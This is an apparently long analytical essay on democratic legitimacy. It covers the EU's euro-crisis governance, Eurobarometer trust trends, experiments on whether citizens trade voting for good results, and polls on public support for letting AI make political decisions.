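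Moravcsik (2002) argued in *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* that voters already had enough control over the EU through their national governments. The EU could raise only about 1.3 percent of its members' GDP, had no police force, and needed at least 74 percent of the governments' weighted votes to pass an ordinary law. The five issues that mattered most to voters in most western European countries were health care, education, law and order, pensions and taxation, and the EU was not mainly responsible for any of them. Its officials had the most freedom in areas such as central banking and competition law, which democracies usually hand to independent bodies. Moravcsik expected this arrangement to last, "barring a severe crisis".

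Scharpf was more critical of the EU but accepted part of this defence. He thought good results could justify EU decisions as long as those decisions did not impose heavy losses on anyone. Decisions that imposed such losses needed a majority vote within a political community, and few Europeans felt that the EU as a whole was one.

Follesdal and Hix doubted that EU policy met this condition even before the crisis. A single market hurts firms that used to have their home market to themselves, and farm subsidies transfer money from taxpayers to farmers. They also thought a good record was not enough, because people under a benevolent ruler cannot ensure that the ruler stays benevolent and have no say over the successor.

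They also object that it is hard to tell what the public wants without competition between parties. People form many of their political opinions by hearing rival parties argue, and the EU has no opposition party ready to take over with a different programme. This may explain why voters take little interest in EU policy, in which case their lack of interest is not a reason to do without party competition. People who dislike the EU's policies may also turn against the EU itself, as can happen to a regime whose ruling party cannot lose office.

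Follesdal and Hix concede that EU policies may be close to what the average voter wants. They argue that without a contest, nobody can be sure of this or rely on it to continue.

### How the euro crisis created losers

Scharpf (2011) argues in *Monetary Union, Fiscal Crisis and the Preemption of Democracy* that the common currency helped cause the crisis. The account below is his, with later events added.

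1. The ECB set one interest rate for very different economies. Suppose the rate is 3 percent. Where prices rise by 4 percent a year, borrowing costs −1 percent after inflation, and where they rise by 1 percent, it costs 2 percent. Credit is cheapest in the countries that are already booming. Spain and Ireland had enormous housing booms.
2. The booms ended in the financial crisis of 2008. Tax revenue collapsed, unemployment rose and governments had to support their banks. The Greek government had also borrowed heavily in the good years.
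3. Lenders demanded higher interest. Countries with their own currencies could have devalued them to make their exports cheaper, but euro countries could not. Greece, Ireland and Portugal asked the other euro governments and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for rescue loans.
4. The loans came in instalments, with conditions. The Commission, the ECB and the IMF, known together as the troika, checked each government's compliance before it received the next payment. The Greek conditions grew to cover the price of generic medicines and the way social security funds paid doctors. Ireland had to cut its minimum wage.
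5. Voters could change their government but not the programme. Ireland's governing party lost about three-quarters of its seats in February 2011, and its successors carried on with the cuts. In July 2015, 61 percent of Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum. Eight days later their government accepted terms at least as harsh, because the banks had closed and Greece might otherwise have had to leave the euro.

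These policies clearly left many people worse off. In 2011, unemployment was about 15 percent in Greece and 20 percent in Spain, and it later passed 27 percent in Greece. Scharpf called the programmes a "disaster of output-oriented legitimacy" and compared the governments to companies in receivership.

Democracies can survive painful policies. Scharpf's example is Margaret Thatcher, who imposed severe cuts in Britain but had campaigned for her programme and won an election. The Greek and Irish governments, by contrast, had to carry out programmes that looked like terms of surrender, and they could neither point to good results nor say that their voters had chosen the hardship.

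The bailed-out governments, however, asked for the loans, and would otherwise have had to cut spending even faster or default. The lenders were democracies too, and German and Finnish voters had a right to a say in how their governments lent public money. Bertoncini (2013), in *Eurozone and Democracy(ies)*, asks whether the real conflict was between peoples rather than between people and elites. He also separates the "IMF regime" in the bailout countries, where voters lost the most control, from three milder regimes elsewhere.

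Still, Majone himself came to think that the old defence had failed. In *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default* (2014), he writes that European leaders had long presented integration as benefiting everyone, and that after the crisis even inattentive citizens could see its costs. A few creditor countries were dictating solutions to most other governments and to citizens. Majone warned of "a default rather than a simple deficit of democracy".

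SIEPS's *On the legitimacy of monetary union* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about the euro. It considers public support, policy outcomes, fairness and the consent of member states as sources of legitimacy, and argues that democratic control governs all four.

### Governing by rules and numbers

In *Europe's Crisis of Legitimacy* (2020), Schmidt describes the EU's response to the euro crisis as "governing by rules and ruling by numbers". Euro countries were supposed to keep their annual deficits below 3 percent of GDP and their debts below 60 percent. In 2011 they tightened enforcement so that a fine proposed by the Commission would take effect unless a large majority of governments voted against it.

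A numerical target can look neutral while producing bad results. Suppose a country has a GDP of 100 and a deficit of 6, and its government cuts spending by 3. If output also falls by 3 and the state collects 40 percent of output in tax, revenue falls by 1.2. The new deficit is 6 − 3 + 1.2 = 4.2, or 4.3 percent of the smaller GDP. This is still above the EU's 3 percent limit, so the government has to cut again.

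Schmidt argues that EU officials gradually recognised the problem and began to reinterpret the rules "by stealth". They gave countries more time or counted deficits more leniently, but still insisted in public that the rules had not changed. Reinterpreting the rules probably improved the results, but hiding it damaged throughput legitimacy because citizens could not follow or debate what officials were doing.

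### What happened to trust

In its Standard Eurobarometer survey, the Commission regularly asks people across the EU whether they "tend to trust" various institutions. The table shows the percentage who said they did.

| Survey | European Union | National government |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2007 | 57 | 41 |
| Spring 2012 | 31 | 28 |
| Spring 2014 | 31 | 27 |
| Spring 2018 | 42 | 34 |
| Spring 2021 | 49 | 37 |
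| Autumn 2025 | 48 | 33 |
| Spring 2026 | 51 | 37 |

Between 2007 and 2012 trust in the EU fell by 26 points, twice as much as trust in national governments. The timing fits the idea that the EU's support depended on results, but national economic performance cannot explain the whole fall. José Ignacio Torreblanca and Mark Leonard (2013), in *The Continent-Wide Rise of Euroscepticism*, calculated net trust in the EU, the share of people who trusted it minus the share who distrusted it. Over the crisis, net trust fell from +42 to −52 in Spain and from +20 to −29 in Germany, even though German unemployment was falling. Many Germans presumably resented the risk of paying other countries' debts, which is a complaint about who bears the costs.

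Klaus Armingeon and Besir Ceka (2014), in *The loss of trust in the European Union during the great recession since 2007*, analysed Eurobarometer surveys from 2007 to 2011. They found that people's trust in the EU closely followed their view of their own government and economy. Most people know much more about national politics than about the EU, and Armingeon and Ceka argue that they judge the EU by what they think of national politics. If so, trust in the EU fell partly because people thought less of their national politicians. Trust in the EU and trust in national governments could also move together because some people trust institutions in general, or because the EU's demands made national governments look helpless.

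Rubén Ruiz-Rufino and Sonia Alonso (2017) tested the effect of that helplessness in *Democracy without Choice*. They used Eurobarometer data to compare satisfaction with democracy between countries where outside lenders had intervened and countries that kept more freedom to choose their own policies. Satisfaction fell further under intervention, even after they controlled for the state of the economy. This is some of the best evidence that people in democracies care about having a choice as well as about results. But the countries that needed rescuing also had the deepest slumps, and the effect of a slump like Greece's is difficult to remove with statistical controls.

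The EU survived the loss of trust partly because voters could punish their national governments instead. Scharpf points out that voters need not be fair, and tend to blame the governments they can remove. In 2011, the heads of government of Ireland, Portugal, Greece, Italy and Spain left office. An AI that ruled without elected governments beneath it would have no such protection when its policies failed.

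People also distinguished between the EU's conduct and the EU itself. Support for the euro across the EU stayed above half even at its lowest point, and most Greeks wanted to keep the currency even as they voted against the creditors' terms. Some of this was probably diffuse support, but people who feared losing their savings in a chaotic exit would also have wanted to keep the euro.

### The central bank and the limits of its mandate

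Trust also fell in the ECB, which had the strongest claim to be a body of neutral experts. Michael Ehrmann, Michel Soudan and Livio Stracca (2013), all economists at the ECB, attributed the fall mainly to the worsening economy, a general loss of trust in EU institutions and the bank's association with the troubles of commercial banks. Felix Roth, Daniel Gros and Felicitas Nowak-Lehmann (2014) studied 12 euro countries from 1999 to 2012 and found that, during the crisis, trust in the ECB fell as unemployment rose. The ECB largely met its mandate to keep prices stable, so the public seems to have judged it by a result outside its official target.

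That was not unreasonable, because the ECB was by then doing much more than controlling prices. In November 2010 its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wrote to Ireland's finance minister that the emergency credit that Irish banks depended on would continue only if Ireland asked for a rescue loan and committed to budget cuts. In August 2011 Trichet and his successor, Mario Draghi, sent the Italian prime minister a list of reforms that included privatisation and changes to labour law. The ECB began buying Italian government bonds days later. Voters in Ireland and Italy had not given the bank authority over wages or public spending.

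In 2012 Draghi promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the ECB announced that it would buy the bonds of troubled countries without a fixed limit if they accepted a reform programme. Interest rates fell before it had bought any bonds under the scheme. This was probably the most successful decision of the crisis. A group of Germans challenged it in court, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the plan was lawful, and the German Constitutional Court reluctantly accepted the ruling.

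A different programme caused a more serious clash. From 2015 the ECB bought more than €2 trillion of government bonds to push inflation up towards its target. The Court of Justice approved these purchases in 2018, but on 5 May 2020 the German court refused to follow that ruling.

The German judges based their ruling on the right to vote. Germany's parliament had given the ECB power over monetary policy but not over economic policy in general, so if the bank took more power than that, German votes counted for less. Buying bonds on this scale lowered savers' income, raised house prices and helped weak companies survive. The judges held that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed these effects against the benefits, and that the Court of Justice had failed to check. They ruled that the German central bank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB's governing council showed within three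 months that the programme was proportionate.

The court objected that experts with a narrow task had decided who gained and who lost without adequate justification. It did not find that the purchases had failed, and it rejected the claim that they illegally financed governments. An AI with authority to hit an inflation target and freedom to choose the means could also decide who gains and who loses without adequate justification.

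The judgment has serious problems of its own. If the courts of every euro country could overrule the Court of Justice, the ECB could hardly run a common policy. Judges are also no more elected than central bankers, and weighing house prices against inflation is not obviously a legal question. The judgment led the ECB to give better reasons for its policy but not to change it. The bank supplied documents that explained its reasoning, the German parliament declared itself satisfied that July, and the purchases continued.

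### Why trust recovered

By spring 2025 trust in the EU had reached 52 percent, its highest level since 2007, according to the European Commission's *Eurobarometer shows record high trust in the EU* (2025). Trust slipped that autumn and then recovered. In the Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), a survey of about 26,400 people in March and April, 51 percent trusted the EU and 43 percent did not. Support for the euro was 74 percent, the highest since notes and coins appeared in 2002.

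The Commission pays for these surveys, but independent polling also finds goodwill towards the EU. Pew Research Center's *Views of the EU are generally positive across 10 European countries* (2026) reports favourable opinions from 79 percent of people in Sweden, 68 percent in Germany and 46 percent in Greece, the only one of the ten countries without a favourable majority. Britain's departure in 2020 raised the Eurobarometer average slightly, because Britons had been among the most distrustful respondents.

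Better results explain some of the recovery in trust, which rose as unemployment in the EU fell from more than 11 percent in 2013 to 6 percent in March 2026. But trust did not always follow the economy. Between spring and autumn 2015 trust fell by 8 points even though unemployment was falling, as more than a million refugees and migrants arrived and governments quarrelled over them. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026 trust rose by 3 points, while the share of people who expected Europe's economy to get worse rose from 26 to 36 percent.

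The EU also changed how it made decisions. In 2016 it cancelled fines that Spain and Portugal faced for their deficits, and in March 2020 it suspended the deficit limits. That July, eleven weeks after the German judgment, national leaders agreed on a €750 billion pandemic recovery fund. The EU would borrow the money jointly and give much of it away as grants. Governments would write their own spending plans, though the Commission would have to assess them and check progress before paying.

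Trust rose from 43 percent in summer 2020 to 49 percent the following winter, during a deep recession and before the fund had paid out anything, so people could not have been rewarding results they had already felt. They may have liked the more cooperative approach, but they may also have expected the money to help, which would be support based on expected results. The pandemic forced Eurobarometer to replace some face-to-face interviews with online ones, so small changes from those years should be treated with caution.

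Greece and Portugal both went through troika programmes and later returned to growth, but in spring 2026, 79 percent of people in Portugal trusted the EU, the highest share of any member, compared with only 36 percent in Greece. Portugal's slump was much shallower. Its voters also got a new government in 2015 that reversed some of the cuts and stayed in the euro, while Greek voters found that year that they could not change their programme. We cannot tell from two countries which difference mattered more. Greeks are also unhappy with conditions at home. Only 21 percent trust their national government, and 85 percent call the national economy bad.

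Other causes have little to do with how the EU performs or decides. Pagnoncelli (2026), in *Europeans caught between trust and the need for protection*, thinks the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and instability in the Middle East have led people to look to the EU for stability, even though it still seems distant to them. In the European Parliament's spring survey, 68 percent of respondents wanted the EU to play a larger role in protecting them from crises and security risks (Europe Direct, *EU-wide survey*, 2026). People who want protection from Russia may trust the EU more without thinking that its economic policy has improved or its decisions have become more democratic.

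Results and outside threats probably explain more of the recovery in trust than reform does. The recovery fund was more generous than the rescue loans and left governments more choice. But voters still cannot replace the EU's leadership with an opposition, which was Follesdal and Hix's main complaint. Scharpf's worst fear, that trying to save the euro might destroy either the currency or democracy in its member states, has not come true. Trust returned without the contest for leadership that Follesdal and Hix wanted, which counts against the strongest version of their argument. But it took more than a decade to return, and elected national governments bore much of the blame in the meantime.

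## Experiments on whether people in democracies trade procedure for results

During the euro crisis, Greeks and Spaniards lost both jobs and political choice, so it is hard to tell which loss they minded more. Surveys in China and Singapore have a similar problem, because people there experience their government's procedures and results together. Experimenters can separate the two by inventing decisions or governments and randomly assigning each a procedure and a result.

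These experiments mostly use two designs. In a vignette experiment, people read versions of a short story that differ in a few details. Some might read that the local council banned begging and others that residents voted for the ban, and the researchers compare how readily the two groups accept it. In a conjoint experiment, like the one with invented candidates in Vietnam, people choose between two options that differ in several features at once.

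### Acceptance by the people who lose

When a town starts charging drivers to enter its centre, those who opposed the charge need a reason to accept it other than liking the result. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent, and a procedure is best judged by whether it secures it.

Losing a vote in a democracy still causes resentment, even though the losers had the same vote as everybody else and may win next time. Anderson and Guillory (1997), whose work Weil and Hänggli Fricker review, found that people on the losing side are less satisfied with the political process than the winners, though the gap is smaller in systems that aim for consensus.

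Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) ran 28 experiments in Sweden to see how much a government can gain from a better procedure. In nine of them, they gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and randomly varied how each class decided. The other experiments were vignettes, many of them about banning religious symbols in schools. Participants first said which result they wanted. Afterwards they rated how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

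Getting the result they wanted raised people's acceptance about twice as much as a better procedure did. In many of these comparisons the better procedure was a direct vote, which is probably the strongest procedure a government has but can seldom be used. Whether experts or elected representatives made the decision rarely mattered. The last experiment, with 1,001 Swedish adults, was about a local ban on begging, a heated issue at the time. Deciding by referendum instead of in the council had no statistically significant effect on acceptance, but the result had a large effect.

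Earlier researchers were more confident that fair procedures lead people to accept decisions, because people who call a procedure fair also tend to accept its outcome. But whether people call a procedure fair depends partly on whether they won. An invented example, with every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, shows how the correlation can mislead.

1. A referendum raises perceived fairness by 0.2, and each unit of fairness adds 0.5 to acceptance. The referendum therefore adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
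2. Winning also raises perceived fairness by 0.2, which adds another 0.1 to acceptance.
3. Winning adds a further 0.1 directly, because people like getting their way. Its total effect is 0.2, twice that of the referendum.

A researcher who looked only at fairness ratings and acceptance would find a strong link between them and credit the procedure for acceptance that winning had partly caused. Esaiasson and two colleagues found a similar bias in research on politicians who try to respond to the public. Listening and explaining led to more acceptance than following majority opinion, but the losers found it hard to believe that the politicians had responded at all.

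Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* tested more directly whether having a say makes a decision more acceptable. A sum of money would go either to one participant by raffle or to a charity, and some participants were told they had a say in the choice. People who got the result they preferred found the decision much more acceptable, but having a say generally made no difference. *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland*, by Fricker, Wellings, Zai and six others (2024), drew on four studies of town budgets. It found that perceived fairness was crucial, but that even a fair process could not fully make up for a disappointing result.

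These findings suggest that a vote may not reconcile people to a decision they hate. They don't favour rule by results either, because a "favourable" result in these experiments is one that the particular person wanted. A ruler who has only results to offer cannot justify the charge to drivers who didn't want to pay to enter the town.

The Swedish experiments also have limits. Most participants were aged 16 to 19, although the adults gave similar answers. All the participants lived in a democracy, and people who accept a ban from an unelected official may do so because they know that elected politicians could reverse it.

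### When everyone wants the same result

Rulers who base their authority on results usually promise things that nearly everyone wants, such as growth or trains that run on time. In *Why it's not just about the outcome*, Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2018) studied one such result, an underground line. They asked 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and Britain to choose between invented commissions that would build it. The commissions differed in who sat on them, how open they were, how far they overspent and how much power they had.

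Overspending affected people's choices most. They were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission that went over budget by at most 10 percent than one that went over by 20 to 30 percent. But they also preferred directly elected members to independent experts or delegates from local government, and wanted the commission to be open about its work.

Respondents preferred elected members about as strongly when a commission kept to its budget as when it wasted money. This counts against the well-known theory that people care about procedure only when things go wrong. The American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse said such people want "stealth democracy", a government that runs in the background and leaves them alone. If they were right, the preference for elected members should have been stronger when the commission wasted money.

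The preference for an elected commission grew stronger when the commission could act without local authorities' approval. So people care more about electing decision-makers who have the final say than those whom someone else can stop. An experiment in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate before its 2011 election found a similar pattern. Voters wanted more immediate control when their core interests were at stake, although acceptance did not depend on the decision-making procedure in general.

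Budget overruns are a fairly mild test of whether people will trade elections for results. In the experiment's scenario, nobody lost their home to the new line, and overspending never exceeded 30 percent. The respondents might have cared less about elections if they had been choosing between a line that opened and one that never did.

### Paying for a say

People answering a questionnaire may praise participation because it sounds good and praising it costs them nothing. The tax experiment in *Outcomes or participation?* (Engel, Mittone and Morreale, 2023) made people pay for participation. Engel looked back on this experiment in 2026, but the account in the original paper is more complicated than his short summary.

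The 98 participants, nearly all students in the Italian city of Trento, could each earn 100 tokens, worth about six euro cents apiece. They owed 30 tokens in tax but could pay any amount up to that, and they knew that nobody would check or punish them. Ten public bodies could receive the money. Almost everyone was happy to fund the Red Cross or the local hospital, but few accepted the army or the tax authority.

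Participants said how much they would pay to replace the random draw with each of three voting rules, and how much tax they would pay in each case. The table gives the averages in tokens.

| How the recipient is chosen | Offered to escape the random draw | Tax paid |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | – | 4.3 |
| The most popular body takes everything | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| The top three get a half, a third and a sixth | 4.7 | 10.9 |
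| Each body gets a share in proportion to its support | 4.9 | 11.5 |

Participants clearly paid to have a say. There is only thin evidence for Engel's later claim that they paid more for a greater say, because the offers differ by about half a token and the difference was only borderline significant in one of the two analyses. Their tax payments varied much more with the rule for choosing the recipient. They paid nearly twice as much when the most popular body received all the money as when the recipient was drawn at random, and still more under the other two rules.

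Participants offered more for a vote when they expected to like the result, which supports Engel's view that they mainly wanted to influence where the money went. The researchers asked everyone to guess which three bodies were most popular. They estimated that a participant who disliked all three would offer only about one token for a vote, while one who was content with all three would offer about five.

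Engel and colleagues also conclude that having a say has some value in itself, because the voting rules raised tax payments by exactly the same amount whether or not the analysis controlled for people's hopes of influencing where the money went. This evidence is weaker than it appears. Every participant answered for all four rules, so controlling for a fixed characteristic of each person could not have changed the average difference between the rules.

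A better argument that people value participation in itself is the paper's estimate that even someone who approved of none of the ten bodies would pay 4 to 5 tokens more under a voting rule. But such a person would be very unusual, since almost everyone approved of the hospital. It is plausible that people place a small value on participation itself, but the experiment doesn't firmly establish this. Having a greater say also didn't make up for disliking where the money went.

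### The price of free elections

Deciding who gets a few tokens is very different from choosing a government. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, asked about whole societies. In late 2021 and early 2022, they showed 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States seven pairs of invented countries. The countries differed in whether they held free elections, whether they had public health insurance, how rich and how equal they were, and whether people got ahead by effort or by connections. The descriptions also gave the income the respondent would have there.

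Including personal income let the researchers express the value of everything else in money. Suppose free elections raise a country's rating by 2 points, and extra income equal to the national average raises it by 1 point. A person would then need extra income of twice the national average to be equally content without free elections. The table gives the actual estimates as percentages of average national income.

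| Extra income needed to give up | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 168% | 236% | 219% |
| Public health insurance | 65% | 200% | 54% |
| Advancement by effort, not connections | 15% | 55% | 40% |
| A more equal society | 2% | 40% | 1% |

On these figures, people on average pay would give up free elections only if their income roughly tripled. France was the only country where respondents valued anything else nearly as much as free elections. Respondents put little value on living in a richer country if their own income didn't rise too. Brazilians valued it modestly, and French and American respondents put no detectable value on it. This is a problem for governments that justify their rule by national growth.

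The exact prices are less reliable than the ranking. Incomes in the experiment ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so nobody was offered a tripled salary. Adserà and colleagues extended a straight line far beyond that range. Their estimates are too low if each extra euro matters less than the one before, and too high if respondents barely noticed small differences in an imaginary salary. Respondents may also have taken "no free elections" to mean censorship and secret police, which the descriptions did not mention, in which case the estimated prices reflect more than the value of elections.

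The averages also hide disagreement, since up to a quarter of respondents gave elections no weight or preferred to live without them. Still, the researchers had difficulty putting together any package of other benefits that would persuade a majority to give up elections.

People may be more willing to give up elections for safety, which the earlier experiments did not offer. Chu, Williamson and Yeung studied such trade-offs in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. People in all six countries gave priority to living in a safe country with free and fair elections. Many would give up the elections to avoid living in a dangerous society, but not to become wealthy. This fits the history of rulers who came to power by promising order. It also means that people who value elections highly when the alternative is money may value them less when they are frightened.

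### Whether "democracy" means elections or results

These estimates would be misleading if people in some countries used the word "democracy" for any government that serves them well, as the Chinese government encouraged in its 2021 white paper. In *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy*, Chu, Williamson and Yeung used a conjoint experiment with 6,150 people in the same six countries to test what people think makes a country democratic. In every country, people put the most emphasis on free and fair elections and civil liberties. A University of Oxford summary (2024) adds that there was little sign of an "authoritarian" redefinition of democracy taking hold, even in Egypt or Thailand.

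China was not among the six, and decades of official teaching could have had more effect there. People can also know what democracy is without wanting it. But the finding makes it harder to argue that people outside the West already regard good results as a form of democracy.

### What people want from experts

Many surveys find support for giving independent experts a larger role in government, or even having them replace politicians. Yet Adserà and colleagues note that in almost every country in the large international surveys, more than 90 percent of respondents prefer democracy to alternatives such as military rule or management by technocrats. People can hold both views if they want experts to help elected politicians rather than replace them. The survey questions seldom make clear which role the experts would have. They also tend to use the flattering word "expert" without identifying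 who the experts are.

In early 2025, researchers in Finland showed 2,546 people a report on inflation, climate change or immigration and attributed it at random to the government, a university research group or a think tank. People rated the university's report about 8 points more likely to be true than the government's on a 0-to-100 scale. The advantage was almost 13 points for inflation but 5 for climate change and 7 for immigration, where opinions are more entrenched. Think tanks had no such advantage, and people were less willing to see policy change on their advice.

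The university's name helped more with people whose opinions the report contradicted. So experts may win over some of the people whom a decision disappoints, a group the voting procedures in Sweden did little to win over. However, believing a report is easier than accepting a loss. *Matter of Life or Death*, a Finnish experiment on euthanasia with 1,243 people, asked about a decision by parliament instead. Involving experts made the decision seem more legitimate, as did involving ordinary citizens, but whether people liked the outcome mattered most.

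The second experiment in the 2025 survey, which was more troubling, had respondents read a proposal to ban lawful demonstrations. Most disliked it, and its average acceptability was 23 out of 100. But they rated it 4.5 points higher when it came from university researchers instead of the government. An expert source can make people slightly more willing to accept a restriction on their own rights.

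University researchers had no significant advantage among supporters of the Finnish government of the day, and 58 percent of the sample were dissatisfied with that government. Some of the enthusiasm for experts probably comes from dislike of whichever politicians are in office and might fade after a change of government. The experts in these experiments were also limited to giving advice. When Strebel and colleagues offered people experts who would run something, respondents preferred elected members.

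### Why people overlook procedure in one decision and still prize elections

In the Swedish experiments, it hardly mattered whether experts or elected representatives made a decision. In Brazil, France and the United States, people valued free elections above every other option they were given. The experiments asked about different things, so these results need not conflict.

A resident who loses the argument over begging can campaign against the council at the next election, but someone who gives up elections has to live with every later decision, including those of future rulers not yet known. People can therefore reasonably care little about who decides one question and still refuse to give up the power to remove whoever decides them all. The underground experiment supports this reading, since people cared more about elected members when nobody else could stop the commission. So does evidence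 from the euro crisis that satisfaction with democracy fell further where outside lenders had narrowed voters' choices.

Part of the contrast may come from the methods. It is easy to defend elections in an imaginary country, but harder to accept a vote in which your class has just turned down a real party. The Swedish experiments with real money are more realistic in that respect, although the stakes were tiny. But method probably doesn't explain everything, because Strebel and colleagues found a preference for elected members even in a question about buses and trains, a topic that gives people little reason to take a stand on principle.

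These experiments suggest that citizens of democracies will often let unelected people make particular decisions if elected officials can take that power back. Most central banks work this way. The experiments give little support to step 3 of the argument, that results would be enough even without elections, and participants did not have to fear police or censors when they answered.

The tax experiment leaves room for the argument that good results can replace democratic authorization. If people want a vote mainly to get the results they prefer, they might give it up for a ruler who was certain to deliver them. None of these experiments offered such a ruler, and a good record so far does not guarantee future results, as Follesdal and Hix pointed out in their criticism of the EU.

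## Polls, AI candidates and AI in government posts

The experiments on elections and experts compared humans with other humans, but Step 4 of the argument claims that people would credit an AI system for good results as they credit a human government. In polls since 2019, between a quarter and a half of people in several democracies have said they would hand political decisions to AI. Far fewer have voted for candidates who promised to do so, and the two governments best known for bringing an AI into the cabinet have left the decisions to humans.

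### What the pollsters asked

IE University in Spain ran two of the earliest surveys. In January 2019 it polled 2,500 adults in seven western European countries, and a quarter preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* describes the AI's role in one place as making the decisions and in another as guiding them, so some of that quarter may have wanted an AI adviser rather than an AI ruler. In the same survey, 70 percent thought that unchecked technological innovation could do more harm than good.

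In 2021 the university asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some national legislators with an AI that had access to citizens' data. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* reports that 51 percent of Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66 percent in Spain, 59 percent in Italy and 75 percent in China, but 69 percent of Britons and 60 percent of Americans were opposed. If the sample was split evenly, each country had about 250 respondents and a margin of error of about 6 points. By that estimate, the 54 percent opposed in Germany is within the margin of error of an even split, but the results in Britain and China are not.

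A newer American poll tested a broader proposal, which was to take power from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI system authority over the majority of public policy decisions. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, conducted between 31 October and 2 November 2025. Rasmussen Reports headlined the results *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), but 49 percent were against the proposal. Thirty-five percent were strongly opposed and 21 percent strongly in favour. The poll excluded people over 39, and older people were less supportive of the idea in the 2021 survey.

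For *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed people in Britain and Japan in November 2024. They asked separately how much respondents would support AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions and how much they would support "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". Respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

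| Average support, 1 to 5 | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps members of parliament decide | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots decide for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five Britons chose the lowest answer when asked about replacement, and almost half chose it even when asked about help. The word "robots" may have put some people off, and the analysis leaves out about a quarter of the British sample, who skipped a question or answered "don't know". Still, this is the most careful of the polls, and its respondents showed the least enthusiasm.

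### How a question can make AI look popular

The 2021 question combined cutting the number of legislators with giving their seats to AI, and the cut is popular even without AI. In September 2020, almost 70 percent of Italian voters backed a referendum to cut their parliament from 945 elected members to 600. Eight months later, IE University reported that 59 percent of Italians would replace some legislators with AI.

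Suppose that, out of 100 people, 30 want fewer politicians and do not care what happens to the empty seats, 21 want an AI to fill them, and 49 oppose the whole idea. A poll that asks about replacing some politicians with an AI would report 51 percent support, although only 21 people wanted AI legislators. To separate the two groups of supporters, a pollster could ask half the sample about reducing the number of politicians and the other half about replacing the same number with an AI. The difference in support between the two halves would be the effect of adding the AI.

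The polls also seldom compare AI with any alternative except the politicians people already have. In September 2026 Ipsos published a survey of how much people in 31 countries trust various professions and institutions. *Un sondage l'affirme* (Chauvin, 2026) reports that 15 percent of the French trusted AI assistants such as ChatGPT, compared with 10 percent for government ministers and 8 percent for politicians. These figures support its headline that the French trust their AI more than their politicians, but far more of them trusted doctors (70 percent), scientists (63 percent) and teachers (54 percent). Someone who wanted to replace politicians with whoever the French trust most would therefore not choose a chatbot. The survey also did not ask who should govern, and few people who trust their doctor want the doctor to set taxes.

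People give up nothing by saying yes in a poll, and these questions did not mention what they would lose. IE University's proposal left some human legislators in place, so a supporter could expect to go on voting for them. The American question did not say whether voters could take the power back, or who would own and maintain the system. That last omission matters because people may distrust those who run the system. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that surveys in Europe and America have found distrust of the executives who promote AI as well as of the technology. When Adserà and colleagues measured how much income people would want in exchange for free elections, the answer was roughly triple their income.

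Some of the American answers may not be serious. Support was similar for very different proposals: 41 percent would let AI control most policy, 36 percent would let it determine people's rights, and 35 percent would let it command the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war. People who had thought about each proposal would probably have distinguished more sharply between controlling policy and commanding militaries.

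Half of Hispanic respondents supported the proposal on rights, compared with 29 percent of white respondents, and the youngest voters were the most supportive of the proposal on militaries. Pew Research Center has found that Hispanic and young adults give the most bogus answers in online polls that anyone can sign up for. In one of its tests, 12 percent of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The Heartland poll mixed telephone and online interviews, so this problem may affect only part of the sample, and the groups may also really differ. But people who click "yes" to anything could easily account for a few points of the support it found.

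### Whether distrust of politicians explains the support

The pollsters themselves attribute support for AI to a loss of faith in politicians. Diego Rubio, who directed the centre behind the 2019 survey, linked its result to growing mistrust of governments. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute imagines young voters asking how much worse AI could be than institutions that are already "broken, corrupt, and ineffective". If they are right, support for AI is mostly a protest and might disappear under a more popular government.

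Evidence from Britain and Japan goes against the idea that support for AI in government is a protest by people who distrust their government. Pickering and colleagues found no link in Britain between trust in government and support for letting AI make its decisions. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were slightly more supportive. Each extra point of trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, went with 0.05 points more support on a five-point scale, which implies a difference of 0.3 points between the least and the most trusting.

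They also cite research in Germany by Pascal König (2023), who found that people with populist views were more sceptical of AI in politics. In his study, supporters of AI in politics tended to judge democracy by how efficiently it delivers and to care less about taking part. This finding fits performance legitimacy best, since people who already judge governments by their output seem more open to an AI that might deliver more of it.

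These are correlations, and distrust of politicians could still be driving some support for AI in government. People who distrust both ministers and machines could mask the effect of those who distrust only ministers. Trust in the current government is also not quite the same as trust in politicians in general. But the polls did not test the "broken institutions" explanation, so they do not establish it as fact.

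### Why support was so high in China

Three-quarters of the Chinese respondents in the 2021 survey would have given legislators' seats to an AI. One possible reason is that they would give up less political power by doing so than voters in a country like Spain. Ordinary Chinese citizens do not directly elect the members of the National People's Congress, which rarely does more than approve what the party leadership has decided. Respondents may also have assumed that the party would control the AI, in which case they were endorsing a new tool for the same rulers. And because the government promotes AI as a national goal, some may have seen enthusiasm for it as the safe answer in a survey.

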